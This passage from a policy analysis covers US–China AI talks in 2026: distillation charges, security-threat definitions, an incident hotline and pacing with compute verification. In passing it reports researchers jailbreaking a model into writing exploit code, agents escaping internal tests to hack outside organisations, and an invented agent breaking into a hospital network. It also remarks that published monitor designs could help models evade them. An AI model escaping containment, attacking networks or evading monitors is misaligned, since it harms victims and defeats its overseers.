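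The advisory describes a campaign by Moonshot going back to at least mid-2025 and says that the company used data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Khalid wrote six days later that the administration had published no proof. That was still defensible in a strict sense, because outsiders can't check the account records behind the agencies' conclusions, but by then the American case included the advisory as well as a post on X.

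The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role. They say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that knowing about the campaigns is not the same as directing them. The difference matters for any rule between governments, because under the 2015 wording a government must not "knowingly support" theft, and one that merely knows what its companies are doing could say it has complied. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's development in AI.

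In November, Reuters reported on its review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents did not tell companies to distil American models. One US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people who knew how Chinese developers work said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

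Nobody has published a measurement that settles how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not quantify its contribution. There is now a lot of evidence that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, but much less that their progress depends on it.

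Reuters also reported that the two governments had discussed the matter before Khalid wrote. At meetings in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting the outputs of American models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitment.

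That exchange suggests a way to turn the grievance into a rule of conduct. Washington objects only to some kinds of distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios praising "legitimate" distillation and condemning the large-scale, covert kind. The two governments could allow distillation but ban some of the methods used for it, such as opening accounts under false identities or reselling access to get around a vendor's restrictions. Investigators can check for false accounts more easily than for intent. The monitoring that Khalid wants from vendors would detect many of the same accounts, because spies and distillers both need to hide who they are.

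Beijing would notice that such a rule favours the Americans. The Commerce Ministry says many American companies distil Chinese models too, but they have little need of false accounts because anyone can download an open-weight model. The advisory also recommends that American vendors give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, which could undermine trust in those vendors. SecureWorld and The Next Web both point out that a vendor can mistake an honest customer for a distiller, and the customer would have no way to know.

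### Beijing's two conditions

Yuyuan Tantian set out two conditions for the talks in a 30 August post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". The account often signals official thinking but does not formally speak for the government.

1. All the participants must jointly draw a line between "genuine security threats and mere technological competition".
2. Before any "substantive" discussion, the United States must prove that its own AI companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules.

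These conditions are more than procedural, although Khalid treats them that way. A government that helps decide what counts as a security threat also helps decide which American restrictions are legitimate. Those restrictions could include export controls, which almost every American proposal keeps out of the talks. Beijing did not insist strictly on the second condition, since He Lifeng met Bessent three weeks later although Washington had passed no new rules for its companies. The word "substantive" still allows Beijing to say that the real discussion had not yet started.

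Washington would struggle to satisfy the second condition, because its security reviews of new models are voluntary. Anthropic itself argues that rules should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. Beijing's position was also awkward, because within days of the post China signed the Carolina Principles, which discourage AI-specific regulation, which would include an audit rule.

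The same rule can also affect the two countries differently. Suppose both required developers to be able to shut off a customer who is misusing a model. OpenAI and Anthropic could comply immediately, but a company that releases open weights could not, and most such companies at the frontier are Chinese. Beijing could object that the rule was aimed at its industry, much as Washington could object to a rule against keeping models closed.

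### Why the line is hard to draw

Distillation can be both a competition issue and a safety issue. The advisory cites a threat to "U.S. technological leadership", which is plainly competition by Beijing's standard. But a copied model that can write attack code could also be dangerous, especially if it lacks the original's safeguards.

An open-weight model that helps with cyberattacks is a harder case. In an invented example, a Chinese company releases such a model, and testers find that it can turn 45 of 100 known flaws in common software into working attacks. Whether that makes the model a threat depends on what it is compared with.

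| Compared with | Successes out of 100 | Difference made by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The best open-weight model already available | 30 | 15 more |
| An American closed model without its safeguards | 60 | 15 fewer |
| The same American model as the public can use it | 2 | 43 more |

Chinese officials would prefer the second comparison, in which an American company has built something more dangerous and nobody has called it a threat. American officials would prefer the third, because a criminal can't normally use the closed model without its safeguards. The first comparison is the fairest, since it measures what the release adds to what attackers already have. Someone must still decide whether 15 more successes are a security threat, which depends on the software involved and how quickly its owners can repair it. Defenders can also use the model to find the same 15 flaws before attackers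 do.

Companies have begun to work on a common scale. Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, is drafting a framework that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone can obtain it.

The framework was designed for closed models and would rate open ones poorly. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so an attack may take little effort after the download, and anyone can obtain the weights. If the two governments adopted these criteria for whole models, an open-weight model would score badly on the last criterion simply for being open, and Beijing would call that disguised competition.

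The June dispute over Fable 5 shows that the line is hard to draw even inside one country. The US government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the US government treated something a Chinese model could already do as a national security threat.

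A workable definition might count a model from any country as a genuine security threat if its release would let criminals, or a system that nobody controls, cause serious harm that existing tools do not allow. Applying the same standard to every country would also offer a way to apply Beijing's second condition. Outsiders can't know a government's motives, but they can ask whether it would impose the same limit on one of its own companies. The June order is mixed evidence about the United States. It was issued for cybersecurity reasons and badly hurt an American company, but it applied only to foreign users.

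Even if the two governments agreed on the definition, they would still need common tests to settle the comparison and the threshold. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Lab could run the same tests on the same models from both countries and compare the results. They could do this without deciding whether companies should release open weights, a subject that MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the talks. The governments would be unlikely to agree on whether a model is a threat if the two organizations could not agree on what it can do.

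## A line for AI emergencies

Agreeing on common tests takes months, but an AI agent can break into a foreign network within hours. The Center for American Progress wants Washington and Beijing to set up an "AI red phone", a channel for sharing urgent safety concerns in real time. Its report covers the idea in two sentences and acknowledges that such lines have a "mixed history" between the two countries. It does not specify which concerns count as urgent, who would answer, what the caller must disclose or what should happen next. Lim and Kok reported that Bessent proposed his own notification system at the September talks without explaining how it would work.

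Those gaps matter because the two governments already have emergency lines and have often failed to use them. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Christian Ruhl, 2024) lists two publicly known lines: a hotline between Beijing and Washington dating from 1998, and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, dating from 2008.

### A hotline and a duty to notify

The Cold War "red phone" between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, carried written messages rather than calls over cable and radio-telegraph circuits, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. War on the Rocks reports that the two governments used it dozens of times.

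A hotline lets leaders talk but does not oblige them to. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union supplemented theirs with an agreement to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless. Ruhl proposed AI versions of both the hotline and the agreement shortly after the Geneva talks. His incidents agreement could also require notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. That requirement would be much harder to accept, because the notices would reveal a country's progress to its rival.

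The two arrangements differ most when a government says nothing about an incident. If the truth comes out, that government has broken its word under a duty to notify, but not under a voluntary channel. A written notice, unlike a voice call, arrives even if the other side doesn't want to talk. But a call lets experts ask questions and clear up a confusing message, so a good channel would probably start with a written notice and follow it soon afterwards with a call between technical staff.

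Governments can agree on such a duty quickly after a serious accident. The Soviet Union acknowledged the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 only after Swedish monitors had detected the radiation. That September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which entered into force a month later. An emergency involving an AI agent would release no radiation for other countries to detect, so a government would find it easier to keep quiet about it.

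### From the incident to the reply

Karson Elmgren, who co-wrote IAPS's design for a standing dialogue, had worked with a colleague, Koh, on a fuller plan for a channel. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, came out soon after the May summit. It proposes using the channel for sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and which need an urgent, large-scale response. The cause could be a malfunction, a break-in, misuse or unexpected behaviour. The plan excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and incidents that one side clearly attributes to the other's government.

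Officials would often have to apply a definition like this before they knew how much harm an incident had done. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Three kinds of event trigger a response immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: a model helps someone with a CBRN weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control of a system. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

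Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for international coordination, two for a lesser alert, and three for neither. A state's AI-assisted espionage campaign reached the top level, but an autonomous agent that acted against its developer's aims qualified only for an alert. An alleged ricin plot qualified for neither, although Kimmel's working group would presumably want to hear about it. The test shows that sensible-looking criteria can miss events a government cares about, though ten incidents are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

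Elmgren and Koh suggest placing the US end of the line at the State Department, with support from CAISI, and the Chinese end at the foreign ministry, with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The diplomats would run the line and the technical agencies would interpret the messages. This pairing would partly close the gap between expertise and authority that the Asia Society describes, but it leaves out the Treasury, whose secretary leads the talks.

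The messages would contain technical facts and no accusations. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a domestic reporting system in which companies briefly describe the events leading up to an incident, its effects and what they have done about it. Governments could exchange the same information.

How quickly a government can pass on news of an incident depends mostly on how quickly companies report it. American nuclear plants must report an incident within 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says California gives AI developers 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while New York allows about 72 hours, according to GCSP. The AI reports go to state governments, so someone still has to forward them to Washington. *Designing Incident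 Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required reports on general-purpose AI. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that reporting is underdeveloped in both the US and China but do not want to wait for it to mature.

Their plan places the fewest demands on the government that receives a message. The channel is voluntary and for communication only, so the receiver could file the notice without acting on it. At a minimum, the receiver would need to acknowledge the message, warn whoever runs the affected systems and send back questions. Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that agreed contact points, incident categories and emergency procedures would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out in the same article that the September proposal gave companies no role, although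 they would have most of the facts.

### The call that Beijing refused

Kimmel warns that an AI hotline could go unused in a politically sensitive incident, as the Defense Telephone Link did in 2023. That February a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing did not respond to the first American questions and then answered slowly, apparently because Chinese officials did not think the balloon was a big issue, according to RSIS's *A Crisis in Communication*. On 4 February the US military shot it down. Ely Ratner (2023), then an assistant secretary of defence, told the Senate that the Defense Department immediately asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and that Beijing declined. Mo (2023), in *China rejects US call for phone talks*, reported that China's defence ministry explained five days later that the shooting "did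 not create the due atmosphere" for a conversation.

Chinese officials treated the call as a courtesy that the Americans had forfeited, while Washington thought the line was most useful when relations were bad. The problem was this disagreement rather than the equipment, so a better telephone would not solve it.

The incident also resembles an AI accident more closely than Kimmel's brief account suggests. A machine that its government described as civilian ended up where it should not have been. China was slow to explain the balloon and refused to talk after the Americans used force. A duty to notify might have helped with the delay, since it would have given Beijing a reason to explain before Washington demanded it, but it would have done little about the refusal to talk.

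Elmgren and Koh hope that civilian agencies would be less exposed to such breakdowns than military ones. They would also use the line for routine exchanges, so that sending a message on it would not in itself be a political event. The second idea seems stronger, because calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline, which was not a military line, also went unanswered after the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision. The Defense Telephone Link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, by which time an AI agent could have moved through many networks.

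The military line has worked at least once. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley reportedly used the line to reassure his counterpart. Ruhl cites this as one of the few public cases in which such a line seems to have calmed a crisis. Beijing may take calls when it is frightened and refuse them when it is angry or embarrassed, but a handful of cases is weak evidence for any rule.

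### What the US–Russian centres do better

Washington has a steadier channel with Moscow. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each capital, and the centres began work in April 1988. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the defence ministry. They mainly exchange notifications that arms control agreements require, according to *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online.

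The first protocol to the agreement (1987) required messages only about ballistic missile launches, and later treaties required many more. The two sides agree on the format in advance and keep the messages confidential unless they decide otherwise. Either side may also send extra messages as a sign of goodwill. The system does not depend on a leader deciding to make a phone call, and staff from the two centres meet at least once a year to discuss how it is working.

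In 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin extended the system to computer networks. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three channels. The centres could send formal questions about cyber incidents of national concern, the two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information, and a separate line between the White House and the Kremlin would handle the most dangerous cases. An AI channel could divide the work the same way.

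| Step | Center for American Progress | Elmgren and Koh | US–Russian centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Urgent" concerns, undefined | Sudden danger to life or property that needs a large response | Events listed in agreements |
| Offices | Blank | State Department and CAISI; foreign ministry and internet regulator | State Department; Russian defence ministry |
| Message | Blank | Technical facts, no attribution | Format agreed in advance |
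| Speed | Real time | Faster than existing lines | Staff on duty around the clock |
| Receiver's duty | Blank | None | Depends on the agreement |

The comparison with an AI line is imperfect. The centres were never meant to manage crises, so their good record comes from easier work. Governments own the missiles they report and know when they will launch them, whereas a company may lose control of an agent without its government knowing. The other side can also see a missile launch for itself, so hiding one is pointless.

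Politics also affects the messages the centres exchange. Reuters' *US to stop giving Russia some New START nuclear arms data* (2023) reported that in June 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia some of the notifications required by New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, in retaliation for Russian violations. The treaty expired in February 2026, but Russian officials say they remain committed to giving notice of missile launches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

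China has much less of this habit with the United States. The two countries have discussed regular launch notices, yet Beijing reportedly gave Washington little warning of a submarine missile test on 6 July 2026. The five main nuclear powers had also not agreed to an American proposal, made in May, to notify each other of launches. When the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, which may eventually give Beijing more practice. For now, a duty to report AI incidents would require China to report on private software, though it has not regularly notified the United States of its own missile launches.

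### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a large Californian developer is testing an agent that looks for software flaws. The agent leaves its test environment and gets into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it copies records and changes passwords. The times below are invented.

| Hours after the break-in | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Doctors lose access to records; investigators trace the traffic to an American server | The same |
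| 5 | Chinese officials try the embassy and other contacts | The Chinese office sends a written question with the server's address |
| 8 | No answer | American officials find the developer, which stops the agent; Washington sends a first reply |
| 10 | The developer notices the problem and stops the agent | The hospital confirms that the traffic has stopped |
| 34 | The developer's 24-hour deadline to tell California expires | The two technical teams have been in contact for a day |

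Without the channel, Beijing could spend 30 hours knowing that something on an American server had attacked a hospital, while nobody in Washington knew. During those hours, officials would be most likely to mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. The channel helps because it lets the Chinese side ask about the incident. A duty to notify would have done nothing until hour 10 at the earliest, since the developer did not know what its agent was doing. The victim will often be the first to notice an AI incident, so the right to ask and get a prompt answer may be more useful than a duty to volunteer information.

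Three hours is an optimistic estimate for finding the developer. CAISI knows the major laboratories but might not know a small company that rents a model. If the agent ran on a downloaded Chinese model in a third country, both governments might have nothing to report.

In its reply, Washington could name the system, list the accounts the agent had created and confirm that the developer had stopped the agent. The hospital could check much of this against its own records. That would be enough for the hospital to start repairs and for officials to stop preparing for further attacks.

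The notice would show whose agent it was, but not necessarily who had directed it, since a criminal might have hijacked the developer's account. Intent would be even harder to establish, because although the developer could hand over the agent's instructions, Beijing would have to trust that they were complete, and it knows that Anthropic's engineers have worked inside the NSA. A spy agency caught in a hospital network would send the same apology as an honest company, so Beijing couldn't tell them apart from one notice. It could judge better after several incidents in which the facts had checked out.

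The case also shows two weaknesses in Elmgren and Koh's limits. First, a break-in at a single hospital may not need a "large-scale" response, so it could fall outside their definition, though Gomez and colleagues' trigger for loss of control would cover it. Second, if Beijing suspected the US government, officials might decide that the case belonged in another forum just when they most needed an explanation. It would be safer to handle every unexplained incident through the channel until a government concluded that it was an attack.

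### Why a government might stay silent

Even a well-informed government might not send the notice. Telling Beijing how the agent got in would reveal a software flaw that American hospitals might not have repaired yet. Omitting the flaw would protect them but leave the Chinese hospital exposed. An admission could also bring lawsuits against the developer and give critics in Congress or Chinese state media an argument for tighter restrictions. If the agent really had been working for an intelligence agency, Washington would have to admit it, lie or say nothing.

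If the countries were reversed, Beijing would face the same choice, and the balloon incident suggests it might be slow to explain. If China were the victim, Beijing might also hesitate to ask about the hospital, because doing so would reveal how badly defended the network was and how quickly Chinese investigators could trace an intruder.

Some of these obstacles are easier to reduce than others. Keeping messages confidential, as the nuclear centres do, would reduce the embarrassment. The two governments could also adopt the no-blame principle from aviation, where investigators study near misses to prevent accidents. The first message could state only whose system it was, whether it had stopped and whom to call. Details of the software flaw could follow after repairs. But if Washington and Beijing kept the break-in to themselves, hospitals in other countries that used the same software would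 not learn that they needed to repair it.

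## Agreeing to slow frontier development

The boldest of the September proposals aimed to make dangerous AI incidents less likely by slowing the development of frontier models, whereas an incident channel helps after one has happened. Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz published it for the Center for American Progress on 10 September. They wanted Washington and Beijing to start discussing how both countries could slow down if people began to lose control of AI, but they did not expect a treaty or ask for an immediate pause.

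### Why safety research needs time

Conner, Murphy and Fritz think that research on controlling AI lacks time more than it lacks chips, energy or money. Frontier models already help build their successors, and they may eventually improve themselves with little human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. New models would then arrive faster, and safety teams would have less time to study each one. A team that needs six months to understand a model can finish before the next one arrives if models appear yearly, but if they appear every three months, two newer models will have appeared by the time it finishes.

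People inside the companies share this worry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after their systems hacked outside organisations in July, but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

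The main evidence of wider support is an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It appeared in late July with 1,134 signatures from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By September it had more than 1,300. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked Washington to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" when AI systems do more of the development.

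The signatories did not say what those tools should be, and Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for the future and were not asking anyone to change speed yet. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular limit on their own work. The number of signatures also does not show what share of their colleagues agree.

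OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing "as soon as possible", but neither company adopted a formal pause of its own. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The lack of a pause is consistent with that account, but it would also be consistent with the companies supporting a slowdown because they don't expect it to happen.

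### The five deliverables

Conner, Murphy and Fritz suggest that the American side open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and let Chinese officials ask questions. They cite Helen Toner, who thinks that honestly showing China what Americans have observed is "a huge way" to influence it. The Americans should then ask outright whether China is open to developing ways of pacing AI. If it is, the two governments should work towards five results:

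1. an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
2. a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require them to slow development in future;
3. a regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting before the end of the year;
4. a joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on alignment and control;
5. a joint statement by Trump and Xi after the summit.

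The working group would include officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups from both countries. They would compare how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace development, and find out what Beijing means by suggesting "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities. Washington would consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism.

The American delegation could describe how the government had restricted Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in a controlled way. Conner, Murphy and Fritz call these measures a secret, de facto licensing system. They argue that the system shows Washington is willing to act and largely meets Beijing's demand for American rules that bind American companies.

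The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian had asked for public rules and outside audits, but the administration was keeping its criteria secret. An Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models, but only from January 2028. Restricting a release does little to slow development, because a company can keep training the model and using it internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during internal testing, which release rules do not cover. A working group on pacing would have to consider what companies do before release.

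In the joint statement, the two presidents would affirm their concern about misalignment and loss of control and commit to a dialogue about pacing. Its main audience would be companies and research groups, which may not take pacing seriously until a government does. The minimum Kimmel wanted from the summit was an acknowledgement that catastrophic risks require talks. A statement about pacing would be more useful because it would tell officials what to work on, but it would be harder to get. Biden's officials needed more than a year to agree on one sentence about nuclear weapons, and this proposal appeared about two weeks before the summit.

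### Publishing research that China might not match

Conner, Murphy and Fritz argue that a country gains no lasting advantage by keeping better methods of controlling AI secret. A rival without them may build a system that nobody can control, and the damage could spread to everyone. They therefore think the United States might want to publish some safety practices even if China publishes nothing. Chinese developers could then build the methods into open-weight models used around the world.

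An invented example shows when this works. Suppose American developers have a 4% chance of causing a serious loss of control, Chinese developers have a 6% chance, and either accident would harm the United States equally. American researchers then find a method that halves the risk for any developer who uses it.

| What happens to the method | American risk | Chinese risk | Chance of at least one accident |
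|---|---|---|---|
| American developers keep it secret | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |
| They publish it and Chinese developers use it | 2% | 3% | 4.9% |
| They publish it and Chinese developers ignore it | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |
| Chinese developers use it, but it also helps them build models that are twice as risky | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |

The United States gains in the second case even though China has published nothing, because the gain depends on whether Chinese developers use the method. The argument about reciprocity is sound to that extent, but a developer that is short of computing power may skip a method that needs a lot of it. The last row shows that publishing a method would leave the United States worse off if the method did still more to help Chinese developers build powerful models. Publishing it would also shorten the American lead, a harm that the table leaves out.

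That danger is real because safety research often improves products. The technique used to train ChatGPT to follow instructions grew out of work on alignment. Conner, Murphy and Fritz limit their recommendation to alignment and control because they want American companies to guard their other technology. But someone would have to decide which discoveries count as alignment and control, and companies have an incentive to classify anything valuable as a trade secret.

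For open-weight models, the benefit of publishing safety methods would vary by method. Users can easily remove training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so published refusal methods would do little to stop a determined criminal. Most users have no reason to remove training that stops an agent from disobeying them, so that kind of improvement could remain in place after they download the model. Monitoring methods would help only if whoever runs the model set up the monitoring. Publishing exactly how a monitor works might also help attackers, or a future model trained on the text, avoid it.

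China might reciprocate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that Chinese leaders are open to the idea that sharing what they have learned serves China's interests. American developers would gain if China did share, but there is a case for publishing the safest material even if it does not.

### What Beijing's fear for its own survival can explain

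Conner, Murphy and Fritz do not think the two governments need to trust each other. They appeal to the Chinese Communist Party's interest in staying in power, since a rogue AI could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. The Party probably believes it can manage its own labs, they write, and worries more about an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. Beijing should therefore want to know how Washington plans to prevent such a release.

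Some evidence supports their argument, including Xi's July call for human control of AI, which they cite. At the Munich Security Conference in February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to AI Safety in China. But their claim about which laboratories the Party fears most is an inference, as they acknowledge.

Even if the inference is right, it supports less than they need. A government that thinks the danger comes from American laboratories would want those laboratories to slow down, but would see no need to restrict its own. Fear of an American accident gives Beijing a good reason to attend the briefing on Hugging Face and ask hard questions, but not much reason to accept limits on DeepSeek or Moonshot. Beijing might also see falling far behind in AI as a threat to the Party's survival, which McGuire believes is the greater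 fear.

Chinese commentators were also suspicious of the whole American debate. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*, Qi (2026) reported that Chinese experts thought calls to slow down and calls to race ahead both aimed to contain China. Amodei had given them grounds for this by asking for a slowdown and tighter chip controls together. An article in state media is better evidence of Beijing's public position than of its leaders' private fears, but a public position can be hard to abandon.

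### "The Chinese won't pause"

Two days before the Center for American Progress published its report, Bessent rejected a pause at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart, "because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled away from the United States in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson also ruled out a moratorium and said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Experts who spoke to Forlini did not expect the two presidents to agree on a moratorium (*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

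Conner, Murphy and Fritz point out that Bessent's objection depends on what China does. Evidence that China would cooperate might therefore change his mind, though they concede it might not. Which is more likely depends on what each government would do if it knew the other had slowed down.

Each government might prefer to slow down if the other does. In that case, both would be racing only because neither can be sure what the other will do, and reliable verification would be enough to stop them. But each might instead prefer to keep racing while the other slows down. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. An agreement would then need penalties for cheating as well as inspections.

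Bessent's words fit either case. His insistence on winning suggests that he might take advantage of a Chinese pause. But an equal slowdown would leave the American lead roughly where it was, so wanting to stay ahead is not by itself a reason to refuse one. He made the remark to a political audience during an argument about domestic regulation, so it is weak evidence of what he would have said to He Lifeng in private.

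### Plan A

The most detailed description of a joint slowdown is *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in July as a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best people at everything, from 2030 to 2040.

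The plan works roughly like this, according to *A short summary of AI 2040* and to the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two governments declare their computing power, take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. The whole world temporarily stops training new models. People can go on using the models they already have.
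3. Training resumes in data centres that auditors from both countries can inspect. Frontier companies must disclose their algorithms to everyone, but the plan advises them not to release their models' weights.
4. Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same speed. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most brilliant people and use those models to work on alignment.
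5. Each country puts new data centres where its rival could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the agreement collapses, the owner would destroy its chips to keep them from the rival.

Kokotajlo's group considered a complete and lasting pause but preferred a temporary one. Arms control treaties tend to break down eventually, as New START did, and a restarted race could be worse than the first. The group also estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. That would leave 15,000 of every million hidden, and a secret project could use them for as long as the agreement lasted. The group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

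That calculation has to account for better algorithms as well as the number of chips. The third step would make this harder, because a secret project could copy whatever the open laboratories disclosed. Keeping the weights closed reduces the problem, since the project would still have to train its own models.

Kimmel calls Plan A "wide-eyed". China may see such a deal as a covert way to contain its rise, and is reluctant to offer the openness and restraint that arms control requires. Kimmel sees a parallel in China's pursuit of nuclear parity.

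The plan's supporters reply that a freeze on nuclear warheads would lock in China's smaller arsenal, but a shared limit on AI would let China catch up. Alexander calls this an enforced tie and thinks it would appeal to the country losing the race. China would still have to accept the American lead while training was paused, and let foreign auditors into its data centres early on.

The tie that would attract Beijing is also a problem in Washington, because it would end the American lead, which Bessent says the United States must keep. Kokotajlo's group expects the leading American companies to oppose the plan strongly. The group tried to make China behave realistically in the scenario but assumed that the American government would make good decisions, so the scenario is least informative about American politics.

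In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo said he regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario before the agreement with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, according to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on another interview. One limit he suggests would make companies reserve, say, 80% of their computing power for customers, leaving only 20% for research and development.

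He also argues, in reply to Bessent, that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. The evidence on distillation partly supports this, but Chinese developers also do original research and would probably close some of the gap while the Americans held back. Domestic regulation would still address one Chinese complaint, because Washington would be asking Beijing to match rules that already applied to American companies.

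### Checking that both sides have slowed down

A government that slowed frontier development would want proof that its rival had done the same. Inspectors would need to know whether owners are using known data centres as declared, and whether there are hidden ones.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes answering the first question with equipment that engineers could quickly add to existing data centres. Devices attached to the network would record the data passing through it. Inspectors would then repeat some of the recorded work on computers they trusted and compare the results. If an owner claimed to be answering customers' questions but was training a new model, the results would not match.

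Inspectors would not have to repeat every job. If an owner falsely reported 1% of the jobs in a data centre, inspectors who checked 300 jobs at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%. This assumes that the devices record everything and that the owner cannot tell which jobs the inspectors will choose. These checks also would not reveal a data centre that the owner never declared.

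Simpler measures would be easier to agree on but easier to evade. Governments could limit the total computation that goes into a model, or the share of its computation that a company uses for training. The same overview considers such broad totals insufficient and calls verification "indispensable" to any slowdown. One difficulty is that models now learn partly by attempting tasks and being graded, and those attempts look much like ordinary use. Automated AI development, which the employees' letter seeks to pace, is even harder to isolate. An agent that writes code for a customer and one that writes code for the next model may run on the same chips and do similar work.

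Specialists are fairly optimistic that they can solve at least some of these problems. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outlines workable approaches but expects technical and political barriers in some areas, especially AI-enabled weapons. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, also believes verification is possible, such as by proving that certain computers run models but never train them. Amodo works on this technology and has an interest in its success. Alexander estimates that the monitoring equipment will take one to two years to get ready.

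On that estimate, neither government could have properly checked a slowdown in September 2026, even if both had wanted one. This supports Conner, Murphy and Fritz's decision to ask for a working group. They mention critics who think an agreement would be impossible to monitor or enforce, and reply that there is "little downside" to discussing the matter. That reply defends talks better than it defends pacing, because they do not explain how inspectors would do either.

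### Between a treaty and no talks

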